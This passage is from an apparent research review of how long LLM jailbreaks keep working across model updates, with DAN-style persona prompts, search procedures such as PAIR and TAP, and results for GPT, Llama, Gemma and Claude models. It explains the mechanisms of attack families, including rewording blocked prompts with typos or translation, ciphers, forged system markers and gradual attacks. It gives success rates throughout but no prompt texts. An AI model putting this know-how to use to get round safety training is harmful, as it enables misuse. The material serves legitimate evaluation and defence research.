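The researchers chose five prompts from each of 11 large families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two others at random. They also took a random sample of 129 prompts from the remaining families. They used GPT-4 to write 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's rules prohibited, then reviewed the questions. They asked each question five times with each of the 55 prompts, so a full test of one model took 107,250 attempts. They then used ChatGLM, an open-weight model, to classify whether each response answered the question or only described the subject in general terms, which didn't count. ChatGLM's classifications were right for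 about 90% of 400 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand.

| Snapshot | Without a jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Other families, average | Other families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

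The rate without a jailbreak is high because the 13 areas include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which GPT-3.5 barely restricted. Without a jailbreak, the March snapshot answered 97% of the lobbying questions but under 1% of those about fraud. The averages therefore understate how much jailbreaks helped with more restricted subjects. For questions about illegal activity, success rose from 5% without a jailbreak to 52% with an average prompt and 100% with the best one.

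With the June version, the average success rate for the large families fell by only 1.4 percentage points, and at least one prompt still worked almost every time. But on the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded in less than 10% of attempts.

The best result fell from 99.8% to 47.7%, but the November figure came from a different prompt. The prompts that had worked best on the earlier snapshots were among those that fell below 10%, so someone who had relied on one of them since the spring would probably have found that it had almost stopped working.

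The less popular families were harder to eliminate. Three of the 129 sampled prompts, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still had success rates above 80% in November. OpenAI may have overlooked them because few people used them. An attacker needs only one working prompt, but finding one this effective would have taken patience.

### A fix that recognised the wording

On the November version, an average DAN-style jailbreak from a large family got an answer in 10.3% of attempts, about a quarter of the 41.6% rate for plain questions. This suggests that the jailbreak itself was triggering refusals, since the two rates should have been similar if the model had learned to ignore the jailbreak text and judge only the underlying question.

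Shen and colleagues put harmless requests, such as "what is the result of 1 + 1", inside the prompts that no longer worked, and the November version still refused to answer. Evidently the jailbreak prompt triggered the refusal, regardless of the request inside it. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. It could have been a filter in front of the model or extra training on known jailbreaks, which are hard to tell apart from outside.

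Few people have a legitimate reason to use a DAN prompt, so OpenAI could block the whole prompt, even with a question as harmless as "1 + 1", without inconveniencing many legitimate users. At the time, blocking known prompts was far more effective than filtering answers. Applying OpenAI's own moderation service to the March version's answers reduced the average success rate by only 9.1 percentage points. Two other filters, OpenChatKit's moderation model and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails, reduced it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. The unannounced safeguard was probably responsible for most of the 57-point fall between June and November.

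The weakness of the November version's defense was that it depended on the prompts' wording. To test this, Shen and colleagues altered the prompts and tried them again on that version. They used software to translate the prompts into Chinese and back, asked an older version of GPT-3.5 to paraphrase them, and inserted random typos.

| Change to the prompt | Average success rate | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
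| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5, first instruction | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5, second instruction | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Typing errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Typing errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Typing errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

Adding errors to a tenth of a prompt's words raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. None of these changes required knowing why the prompt had stopped working. On average, prompts needed fewer than ten rewrites to beat their original success rate, and the most effective prompts needed fewer than four.

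The fix was shallow but still had some effect. Every average in the table is below the 41.6% for a plain question, so even after rewriting, a typical prompt worked less well than no jailbreak. The average was higher with errors in 5% of the words than with errors in 10%, possibly because too many errors made some prompts harder for the model to follow. The rewritten prompts were still dangerous because an attacker could try several and keep the best.

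These results apply to jailbreaks that had been public for some time. OpenAI could have collected the same prompts from Reddit and JailbreakChat, and Shen and colleagues also reported their findings to the company. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, the developer of the Vicuna model, had acknowledged their report. If OpenAI built its safeguard from the prompts in the census, the November version would be weaker against DAN-style prompts it had never encountered than these results suggest.

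### Time online and working life

Shen and colleagues found five prompts with success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and write that the earliest of them had "persisted online for over 240 days". That is how long the prompt was available on the internet. The success rates come from snapshots of the two models dated March 2023, so they don't show whether the prompt kept jailbreaking ChatGPT for all 240 days.

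A high success rate on a March snapshot is no evidence that the prompt still worked on the latest version of ChatGPT, because a snapshot's weights don't change. The prompt had probably stopped working on GPT-3.5 by the end of the year, since the prompts that were most effective on earlier snapshots succeeded less than 10% of the time on the November one. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison with later versions of GPT-4.

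How long a prompt kept working also depended on which version of the model a person used. A programmer who stayed on the June snapshot after 6 November could probably have kept using the old jailbreaks until OpenAI withdrew that snapshot or put a filter in front of it. Most of those jailbreaks would have stopped working immediately for a programmer who switched to the new snapshot on its first day.

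The three snapshots give a range for how long the prompts kept working. As a group, the prompts worked on the 13 June version and mostly failed on the 6 November version, 146 days later. The results are consistent with OpenAI blocking them all at once with the November release, or in stages on the ChatGPT website over the summer and autumn.

It would be useful to summarise all this as a half-life, the time in which a prompt's success rate falls by half. If the rate declined steadily in this way, the half-life h would follow from any two measurements:

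h = t ÷ log₂(ASR₁ ÷ ASR₂)

Here t is the number of days between the two tests, and ASR₁ and ASR₂ are the earlier and later attack success rates. The averages for the large families give three very different answers:

| Measurements used | Days apart | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| March and June | 104 | About 3,500 days, or nine and a half years |
| June and November | 146 | About 54 days |
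| March and November | 250 | About 91 days |

If the prompts had a half-life, the answers would be roughly equal. They differ so much because the success rate hardly moved for months and then collapsed. The formula also assumes that a prompt's advantage over a plain question shrinks gradually and never becomes negative. But the average prompt's advantage (its success rate minus the rate without a jailbreak) was 27.5 points in March, 25.8 in June and minus 31.3 in November.

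The prompts also differed in age. The sample included the latest prompt from each large family, and in five of the 11 families that prompt appeared after 6 November. Some of the prompts that the researchers tried on the March and June versions therefore didn't exist when those versions came out. The results for those prompts show how well they worked on an older model, not how long they kept working.

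To estimate properly how long jailbreak prompts keep working, researchers would have to choose a set of newly published prompts and test each one on the current product every week, using the same questions and several attempts per question. They would then know to within a week when each prompt failed. This can no longer be done for the DAN prompts, because nobody can now test ChatGPT as it was in August 2023.

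### DAN-style prompts on newer models

There appears to be no published test of the original DAN prompts on the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers may have stopped trying these prompts because they expect them to fail, or companies may test them without publishing the results. Recent work on these models tends to use other methods. For example, most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried on Claude models relied on ciphers. It is therefore unclear whether DAN still works on the newest GPT or Claude model, although the results from November 2023 suggest that the exact old wording would do badly.

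*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for open-weight models. It tested 70 known jailbreaks, including DAN, on 15 of these models, ranging from very small ones to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. AIM, another prompt that gives the model a persona, was one of the three most successful jailbreaks overall. It is almost certainly the 2023 prompt of that name, because "aim" is the most characteristic word in one of the large prompt families that Shen and colleagues identified.

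AIM's average success rate across the 15 models was between 60% and about 73%, compared with about 44% for the same requests without a jailbreak. So at least one persona prompt from 2023 was still useful three years later. This is less surprising for open-weight models, because the researchers ran them without the safeguards that a commercial product adds around a model.

Success rates also differed widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two models, some of the prompts that did best on other models succeeded in only about 6% of attempts. But Shukla and colleagues reached 49% on the same model with a simple learning algorithm that tried the 70 jailbreaks on practice questions and gradually favoured those that worked. The algorithm found other jailbreaks that few people would have thought to use. An attacker with a large collection of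 public jailbreaks therefore doesn't need to know in advance which still work.

The researchers also ran a small test on one commercial model, Grok. They used the mixture of jailbreaks that had worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and succeeded in 21% of attempts. The success rate varied considerably with the model's settings and even with the time of day. The 21% figure is for the whole mixture, so it can't be used to estimate how well DAN or any other single prompt works on Grok.

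*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports a result for DAN itself, but on a much weaker target: Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. In the study, 48 master's students in Rome each had two hours to attack the model, and together they produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian. DAN prompts succeeded in 31.8% of cases, excluding one of the nine tasks. The tasks included getting the model to express gender bias, invent facts or reveal a hidden word, so the figure can't be compared with success rates for dangerous instructions. The result suggests that students in 2025 still knew the DAN approach and could sometimes make it work on a lightly protected model.

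## Which attack families survive model updates?

After a model update, the exact wording of a published jailbreak usually stops working first, and software that writes new prompts for each target usually works the longest. But one prompt from 2023, copied word for word, still worked almost every time on a model from late 2024, and some prompt-writing software did barely better than plain questions on newer models.

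### Text, template, technique and search procedure

When people say that an old jailbreak still works, they may mean the exact published text, the template, the technique or a search procedure. The template is the arrangement of the prompt's parts, such as a character description followed by rules and a gap for the request, which anyone can reuse with different words. The technique is the idea behind the template, such as asking the model to play a character. A search procedure is a method, usually software, that writes a prompt, sends it to the target model and uses the answer to write a better one.

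Most of the original DAN prompts failed on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but some worked again when reworded, so the template was still partly effective.

A developer can block an exact text with a simple list, but needs a classifier that recognises variants to block a template. A technique such as role-play is harder to remove because ordinary customers use it too, and a model that refused all role-play would annoy many of them. A search procedure generates prompts, so the developer can only block the prompts it produces or ban the accounts that run it.

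The attacker's effort rises in the same order. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) timed different attacks on 160 forbidden questions, counting a copied prompt as taking no time. A search procedure called PAIR took 701 minutes for the whole set, or a little over four minutes per question, and the slowest procedure took 36 hours.

### What each family exploits

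*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why safety training fails. First, developers train the same model to be helpful by following instructions and to be safe by refusing some of them. These goals compete, so an attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal looks like a failure to follow instructions. Second, safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model learns from text in many languages and formats, but developers can show it examples of refusing in only some of them. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still cites both weaknesses to explain why hand-written jailbreaks work.

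Persona attacks such as DAN exploit the competition between goals. People want models to play characters convincingly, for fiction, games or practice interviews, but staying in character conflicts with refusing when the character never refuses. These prompts also tend to contain many rules, purposes and formatting demands, which makes them long, distinctive and easy to recognise. In tests by Chu and colleagues, the three most popular prompts on JailbreakChat averaged 677 tokens, compared with 15 for a plain question.

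Other attackers make their text look like system instructions. A model receives the developer's system prompt, the user's messages and its own earlier replies as one sequence of text, with special markers showing where each part begins. The model has no reliable way to check who wrote a passage, so if an attacker imitates these markers or the developer's writing style, it may treat the attacker's text as if the developer had written it. Developers can strip forged markers from a user's message, but an imitation of their style is harder to filter out.

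Some attacks exploit the limited coverage of safety training by writing the request in a cipher, in computer code or in a rare language. This works only if the model can understand the request in that form. When Chu and colleagues translated their questions into Zulu, GPT-3.5 answered 79% and GPT-4 answered 76%, roughly twice as many as in English. The small open-weight models Vicuna and ChatGLM3 answered 18% and 4%, far fewer than in English. A model that gains a new ability can therefore become easier to attack until its safety training covers that ability. Even a small change to a request can fall outside the training's coverage. One of the methods that Huang and colleagues tested changes only the request's grammar.

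In a persuasion attack, the attacker gives the model a reason to comply, such as a claimed profession or official purpose. Whether a request is acceptable often depends on who is asking, and the model usually can't verify who that is. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about a similar ambiguity, since attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in code. If a developer trains a model to distrust every stated reason, the model will refuse honest professionals too.

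Gradual attacks spread the request over a conversation. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with an innocent topic and refers back to the model's replies while moving closer to the forbidden content. Another method splits the request into fragments and asks the model to combine them at the end. Both exploit safeguards that check each message mainly by itself, when the intent is clear only from the whole conversation.

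Some attackers write prompts containing invented exchanges in which a model complies with harmful requests, because models can pick up a pattern from examples. Longer input limits let attackers increase the number of examples from a handful to hundreds. Huang and colleagues tested two methods that use a few harmful examples. Neither they nor Chu and colleagues tested an attack that needs a very long input, so there is less evidence about how well long-input attacks survive updates.

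Automated search with feedback doesn't depend on any one of these weaknesses, so if the developer fixes one, the search may find another. An attacker can usually try many times and learn something from each answer about what the model will accept. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, another scores the target's answer, and the first revises the prompt. TAP is similar but also discards unpromising prompts before sending them.

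### Hand-written and rewritten prompts on GPT-3.5

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compared exact jailbreak texts with a search procedure, using the same 390 questions and three successive GPT-3.5 snapshots as Shen and colleagues. For each question, Takemoto tried 24 hand-written jailbreaks from their collection and counted a success if any of them worked. In his own search procedure, the target model reworded the question until an automatic judge accepted an answer, for up to 25 attempts.

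The hand-written prompts succeeded on 77.2% of the questions with the March 2023 snapshot, 66.1% with the June one and 51.3% with the November one. The rewriting procedure stayed above 80% on all three. On the November snapshot it succeeded on 81.0% of the questions, and each success took about four attempts on average.

These rates for hand-written prompts are much higher than the 10.3% average that Shen and colleagues found for the large prompt families in November, mainly because one success in 24 attempts was enough. When each plain question was asked 25 times, 34.4% got an answer at least once, so the whole collection of hand-written prompts added only about 17 percentage points. The difference between the methods was largest on better-guarded subjects. For questions about illegal activity, asking plainly never worked, hand-written prompts worked for 10% and the rewriting procedure worked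 for 60%.

Takemoto's explanation is that a model can produce wordings that it will itself accept. To test this, he had a different model rewrite the questions. The success rate fell from 81.0% to 65.1% when Google's Gemini-Pro rewrote them for GPT-3.5, and from 83.3% to 67.1% when GPT-3.5 rewrote them for Gemini-Pro. Much of the procedure's success therefore came from fitting each prompt to its target model, a fit that an old prompt loses when the model changes.

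The rewritten questions were also hard to recognise, averaging only 2.5 words longer than the originals on GPT-3.5. Takemoto tested a defence that surrounds each question with a reminder to answer responsibly. It reduced the success rate of the hand-written prompts from 51.3% to 35.9%, but reduced the rewriting procedure's success rate only from 81.0% to 75.4%.

Hand-written prompts did better than the rewriting procedure on at least one subject, questions about a user's own health. They succeeded 93.3% of the time on the November snapshot, compared with 53.3% for rewriting. These questions contain nothing offensive to tone down, so milder wording didn't help. Old prompts can keep working for a long time on subjects that a developer restricts lightly.

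### The drop of 16 February 2024

Chu and colleagues collected similar evidence during an update. In early 2024 they tested their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks, using general API model names that OpenAI could reassign to different snapshots. On 16 February, OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 name from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024.

Every attack except PAIR became less successful on GPT-3.5 around that date. The hand-written prompts and most of the encodings largely stopped working. TAP and GPTFuzz, a program that makes random changes to known jailbreaks, declined somewhat but stayed fairly stable. Success rates continued to fluctuate slightly after the switch, which Chu and colleagues attribute to further minor updates.

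GPT-4 is a useful comparison because its name referred to the same June 2023 snapshot throughout. Its results stayed mostly level, with minor declines for one hand-written prompt and one encoding. Most of the attacks had been public for months by then, so OpenAI had time to block them on GPT-4 with an outer filter, but it apparently didn't do so for programmers during the test. The drop on GPT-3.5 therefore most likely came from the change of snapshot.

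The test covered one update of one model, and PAIR was the only complete exception, so it is not enough to conclude that search procedures survive updates in general. But in both this test and Takemoto's results, which cover two different updates of GPT-3.5, fixed texts lost the most effectiveness and methods that write a new prompt for the current target lost the least.

### A finished prompt and a fresh search

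An attacker facing a new model can run a search again on it or reuse the prompts that the search produced for an old model. Chu and colleagues tested both approaches, first running each procedure on the target model and then sending the target the prompts that the same procedure had produced for Vicuna.

On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 80% of the questions when it searched for new prompts, but on only 40% when it reused prompts made for Vicuna. Plain questions succeeded 38% of the time, so the Vicuna prompts barely helped. On GPT-3.5, the success rates were 62% for a new search, 43% for the Vicuna prompts and 44% for plain questions. PAIR's durability evidently comes from its search procedure, and each prompt it writes may stop working as soon as a hand-written one would.

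A procedure called LAA gave the opposite result. It starts from a fixed template and randomly changes some characters at the end. The prompts it found for Vicuna worked on 99% of the questions with GPT-3.5 and 71% with GPT-4, nearly as many as after a fresh search. The template probably accounts for most of this success, and it suited several models.

This also makes LAA easy to block. Chu and colleagues tested Prompt-Guard, a small classifier for jailbreak prompts, and it stopped almost every attack that starts from a known template, including LAA. With the same classifier in place, TAP still succeeded on 59% of the questions. When they combined eight defences, the success rates of LAA and the hand-written prompts fell to zero, while TAP's fell to 19% and PAIR's to 17%. These figures are averages across several models, some very weakly protected, so they can't be applied to a current commercial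 product.

This comparison of the methods covers three successive Llama models of similar size from Meta. The search procedures generated new prompts for each model. The figures are shares of the 160 questions.

| Attack | What stays the same | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| AIM, a 2023 persona prompt | Exact text | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| MasterKey, a rewritten AIM | Template | 11% | 7% | 5% |
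| GPTFuzz | Templates, with random changes | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| Translation into Zulu | Technique | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| DrAttack, which splits up the request | Technique | 45% | 35% | 32% |
| PAIR | Search procedure | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | Search procedure | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| LAA | Search procedure with a fixed template | 88% | 88% | 55% |

The copied persona prompt did worst, and rewriting it helped very little. Both versions scored far below a plain question, as DAN-style prompts did on the November version of GPT-3.5. This suggests the Llama models had also learned to refuse the style of the prompt. Translation into Zulu became more effective with each version, as one would expect if language ability improved faster than safety training.

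PAIR and TAP were stable, but their advantage over plain questions was small. On Llama 3.1, PAIR's lead was two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The average over all 160 questions may hide a larger effect on the dangerous ones, because models barely restrict many of the others. Across the eight models in the study, plain questions succeeded 86% of the time on political activities and 8% on terrorism. Even so, the Llama results give reason to doubt that every search procedure reliably gets past new safeguards.

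AIM also shows that the exact text of a prompt can keep working for years where nobody blocks it. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same study, added DeepSeek-V3, a much larger and newer Chinese model. AIM succeeded on essentially all the questions with DeepSeek-V3, after scoring zero on Llama 3. An update stops a prompt from working only if the developer has trained the new model against prompts of that kind or put a filter in front of it. An old prompt may work as well on another company's model as it did when it was new.

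### Eleven methods on twelve models

*JailMeter*, published in July 2026, covers later models. Huang and colleagues tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The methods included DAN-era prompts, nested fiction, requests disguised as code, harmful examples, gradual conversations and PAIR. Overall, success rates were lower on models released later, and the decline was clearest within each model family.

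This is good evidence that attack prompts work less well on newer models, but weaker evidence about search procedures. The researchers generated their attack prompts with Llama 2 or GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, wherever a method allowed it, so PAIR's prompts were apparently made for one of those two models and reused on the others. PAIR's results on GPT-4 suggest that a fresh search on each new model could have done considerably better.

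Differences in ability also make the trend harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted attacks only because they couldn't follow complicated instructions and gave confused answers instead. A low success rate on a small model may therefore have nothing to do with safety training. This explanation is less plausible for the larger new models, which follow complicated prompts better than their predecessors did.

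The study's strict definition of success casts doubt on some older results. The study counted a jailbreak only if the model fully answered the original question. Methods that reword, split or repeatedly revise a request can change its meaning until the model willingly answers a harmless question instead. Several of these methods did much worse under this definition than in the papers that introduced them.

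The error can be large. Huang and colleagues hand-labelled 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini that contained no standard refusal. Their published accuracy figures imply that only 73 (22%) were real jailbreaks. They also applied Chu and colleagues' judging method to the same answers, and it would have counted about 305 as successes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chu's method, because Huang and colleagues ran it on a weaker model than the original study used, and on answers chosen for their difficulty. In the original study, the method agreed with human labels on 95% of 640 sampled answers.

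Still, this scoring problem matters more for questions of survival than for most others. If PAIR keeps turning forbidden questions into harmless ones, every new version of the model will answer them, and a lenient judge will score those answers as successful jailbreaks. PAIR will then appear to have survived every update. The same could be true of Takemoto's rewriting procedure. He acknowledges that repeated rewording can change the meaning of a question, and he limited this effect, but didn't remove it, by starting again from five different versions of each question. Some of the durability of search procedures in the early tests may therefore be a scoring error. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 37 jailbreak studies, also found that judges without specific criteria for each question lead to misleading conclusions about how well attacks work.

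More recent results suggest that scoring errors are only part of the explanation. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that Zhu and colleagues tested, got past Anthropic's classifier in 2026 without weakening the model much. FAR.AI recombined old techniques without adapting them to the target, and found universal jailbreaks only on the two weaker models it tested that year. Old techniques in new combinations still work on some of the newest models, but the best-guarded ones seem to require a method that adapts to them.

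### One prompt on many models

The same jailbreak prompt can also work, word for word, on several companies' models. In September 2025, a researcher who was generating examples of misbehaving AI agents noticed that the instructions for this task could serve as a jailbreak. By the researcher's account, making the prompt work reliably on one model took two to three hours. The researcher then spent about three days on checks and found that the unchanged prompt worked on three of the four leading models of the time.

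The prompt combined a claim of authority, a fictional purpose, a persona and an unusual output format, all of which other people had already described. When the researcher removed one part at a time, different models proved vulnerable to different parts. Removing one of them cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied with 47% of the requests without it. The same text may have worked on so many models because a model that resisted one part could still be vulnerable to another.

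The researcher began reporting the prompt that month to developers who had a reporting channel, and didn't publish its text. A 2026 account gives the results of testing the prompt on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and hacking. An automatic judge scored the answers, and only answers with the highest score counted.

The prompt no longer worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5, though it still succeeded every time on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It worked almost every time on the DeepSeek models. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it got answers to 26 of the 29 hacking requests without extended reasoning and 19 with it. On the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot, the success rate without extended reasoning fell from 99% for K2.5 to about 20% for K3. With extended reasoning, K3 refused every request, usually after identifying the prompt as a jailbreak.

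Most of these results compare different models and don't follow one product over time. The Grok results come closest to a before-and-after test. The researcher found Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak between September and November 2025. In later tests, the Grok models were much more resistant, and the newer Grok 4.5 gave only one partly harmful answer. SpaceXAI may have blocked this prompt or improved its general safeguards against biological and other weapons, but it hasn't confirmed either.

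Because the text stayed private, the long time it worked on Gemini can't be compared directly with how long a DAN prompt lasted. Google could not have collected the text from Reddit, although it may have received a private report. Even without the text, Pliny independently developed a jailbreak with a very similar fictional purpose and used it on GPT-5.2. A developer who had blocked only the researcher's wording would probably still have been vulnerable to Pliny's version.

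## Does each new release resist jailbreaks better than the last?

The best-defended models are much harder to jailbreak than those of 2023, but a new release can still be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. In one study, Google's Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 in every test run. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. Neither result is conclusive, because the first study had only three runs per model and the second used a different attacker for the newer model.

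### Evidence of improvement

AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak the newer of two models for biological misuse, and *JailMeter* found lower success rates on later models. Public test sets can exaggerate such progress. If a developer trains a model on the harmful requests that researchers use for testing, the model will do well on the test without being much harder to jailbreak in general.

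Xu and colleagues checked for this by first running 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set from early 2024. Averaged over the attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) was 61.9% on Mistral-7B and 59.2% on GPT-3.5, but 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini. One attack, an automated search, worked on more than 90% of the requests with each of the four older models but on none with o1-mini.

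Xu and colleagues then wrote new requests that overlapped little with HarmBench and repeated the attacks. On HarmBench, the average attack success rate (ASR) against o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 40.2 percentage points lower than against two older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the new requests it was 36.0 points lower, so most of the gain carried over. They also trained the two older models on HarmBench, which reduced the ASR against them on that test set to 32.1%, still well above the 19.8% for the two newer models. They conclude that memorised test data can't explain the improvement.

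This is convincing for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less so for newer models in general. The paper's tables cover nine models on both sets of requests. The five newer models' average ASR was about 15 points lower than the four older models' on HarmBench, but only about 6 points lower on the new requests. (A few models have different scores in different tables, and using the other scores gives about 8 instead of 6.) Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max had the most striking difference between the two sets. The automated search never worked on it with HarmBench requests, but worked with 74% of the new ones. This could be because Alibaba trained the model on HarmBench, although the new requests may differ in other ways.

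The training experiment also shows how much a developer could gain from exposure to a test set. Training on HarmBench lowered the older models' ASR by 27.9 points, more than two thirds of the original gap. The benefit apparently extended to the new requests, but the evidence is doubtful because all 13 scores for the retrained Qwen model on those requests match the retrained Mistral model's scores on HarmBench, which looks like a copying error.

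Two large newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, resisted attacks no better than the older Mistral-7B. All three had an average attack success rate of about 62%. Even the strongest models were vulnerable to ReNeLLM, an attack that hides the request inside a harmless-looking task such as completing code. It succeeded on 68.5% of requests with o1-mini and 79.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison between older and newer models also mixes age with size, since three of the four older models have only 7 or 8 billion weights.

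### Progress depends on the developer

A larger comparison by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found no steady improvement over time. They used PandaGuard, a software framework for testing jailbreaks and defences, to run 19 attacks on 49 models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on GPT and Claude models than on open-weight ones. Without added defences, the success rate was below 3% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and above 20% for DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B. Recent releases differed more from one another than early ones did, and some Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5. The researchers infer that safety depends on deliberate work by the developer and doesn't come automatically with a newer or larger model.

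These rates are low partly because an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave it the maximum score of 10. Methods that needed a model to write the attack prompts used a small one, Llama 3.1 8B. A better attacker model might have narrowed the gap between the strong and weak models.

Some newer GPT and Claude models have also been easier to jailbreak than their predecessors. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares two generations of four model families using the same 726 prompts, which 26 professional testers wrote and half of which included images. The attack success rate rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, and it fell for Mistral's Pixtral models. The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's summary figures don't match the rates it gives for each model. For Qwen, the summary reports a fall, but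 the rates for the two models hardly differ.

### Four generations of Gemma

Prompts written before a model exists can miss weaknesses that a new attack would find. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, therefore made new attacks for each of four generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, and also replayed them on the other generations. The four generations were released between 2024 and 2026.

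Mitra's software began with 400 HarmBench requests. It combined each request with one of six strategies, such as role-play or a false claim of authority, and one of six encodings, such as a simple cipher or ordinary English. It then repeatedly altered and recombined these attacks, sent them to the target model, and had a small language model score the answers. It kept only the highest-scoring attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, which produced an archive of attacks made for that target. Mitra built three archives per model from different random starting points, and sent every attack, unchanged, to the other three generations.

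| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of attacks made for this model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Non-refusal rate of the same attacks | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| ASR of plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| ASR for cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| ASR for misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to jailbreak and Gemma 4 the hardest. Comparing only the first and last generations would hide the fact that resistance fell before it rose. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by successive models, warns of the same problem. The overall rates also hide large differences between subjects. Gemma 4 almost never helped with cybercrime, but more than half of the misinformation attacks worked on it.

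Attacks made for one model and replayed on another succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. These rates include attacks that had failed on their original target, but the drop is still steep. For example, of the attacks made for Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4.

Replaying old attacks is a misleading safety test because attacks rarely transfer between generations. New attacks made for Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for new attacks on Gemma 2. Attacks made for other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 at most 6.7% of the time. If Google had tested Gemma 3 only with old attacks, it could have wrongly concluded that the model was much safer than Gemma 2.

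### The correction of November 2026

The first version of Mitra's paper reported very different results on transfer because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, though many of those answers were relevant but harmless. In November 2026 Mitra published a corrected version, which counts an attack as successful only if the judge also labels the answer harmful. The old method had overstated success by a factor of 2 to 3 for attacks on their own target, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for replayed attacks.

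The old count put the success rate of attacks replayed on Gemma 3 at 44% to 46%, which suggested that many attacks survive from one generation to the next. By the new count hardly any do, but the four generations still rank in the same order. PandaGuard also found much higher success rates with a judge that only looked for refusals than with language-model judges.

Mitra also withdrew a claim of statistical significance, which had come from a programming error. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher ASR than every run on Gemma 2, but three runs per model are too few to rule out chance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them put the three highest results in one group and the three lowest in the other. If the models were equally safe, the probability of such a split would be 2 in 20, or 0.10, and researchers usually require less than 0.05. With four runs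 per model, the smallest possible probability would be 2 in 70, or about 0.03, but Mitra recommends at least five runs.

Gemma 3 also answered more plain harmful requests than any other model, which gives the reversal some support beyond these runs. The exact rates are less certain. A larger model checked 46 answers that the small judge had labelled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label. The success criterion also includes harmful answers that don't address the original request, which wouldn't count as jailbreaks under Xu and colleagues' definition.

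### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

A similar reversal may have happened between two versions of a leading commercial model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Each model faced the search procedure TAP and a second attack, PAP, which rewrites a request once in a persuasive form and doesn't use the target's reply to improve it.

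An automatic judge first flagged possible successes, and a panel of five models from five companies then reviewed them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the answer harmful. This rule is strict because Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the five, confirmed only 20% of the flagged answers, and whenever it rejected one, the other four all had to confirm it. The others confirmed between 58% and 67%.

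| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR of TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR of PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR of TAP, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| ASR of PAP, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

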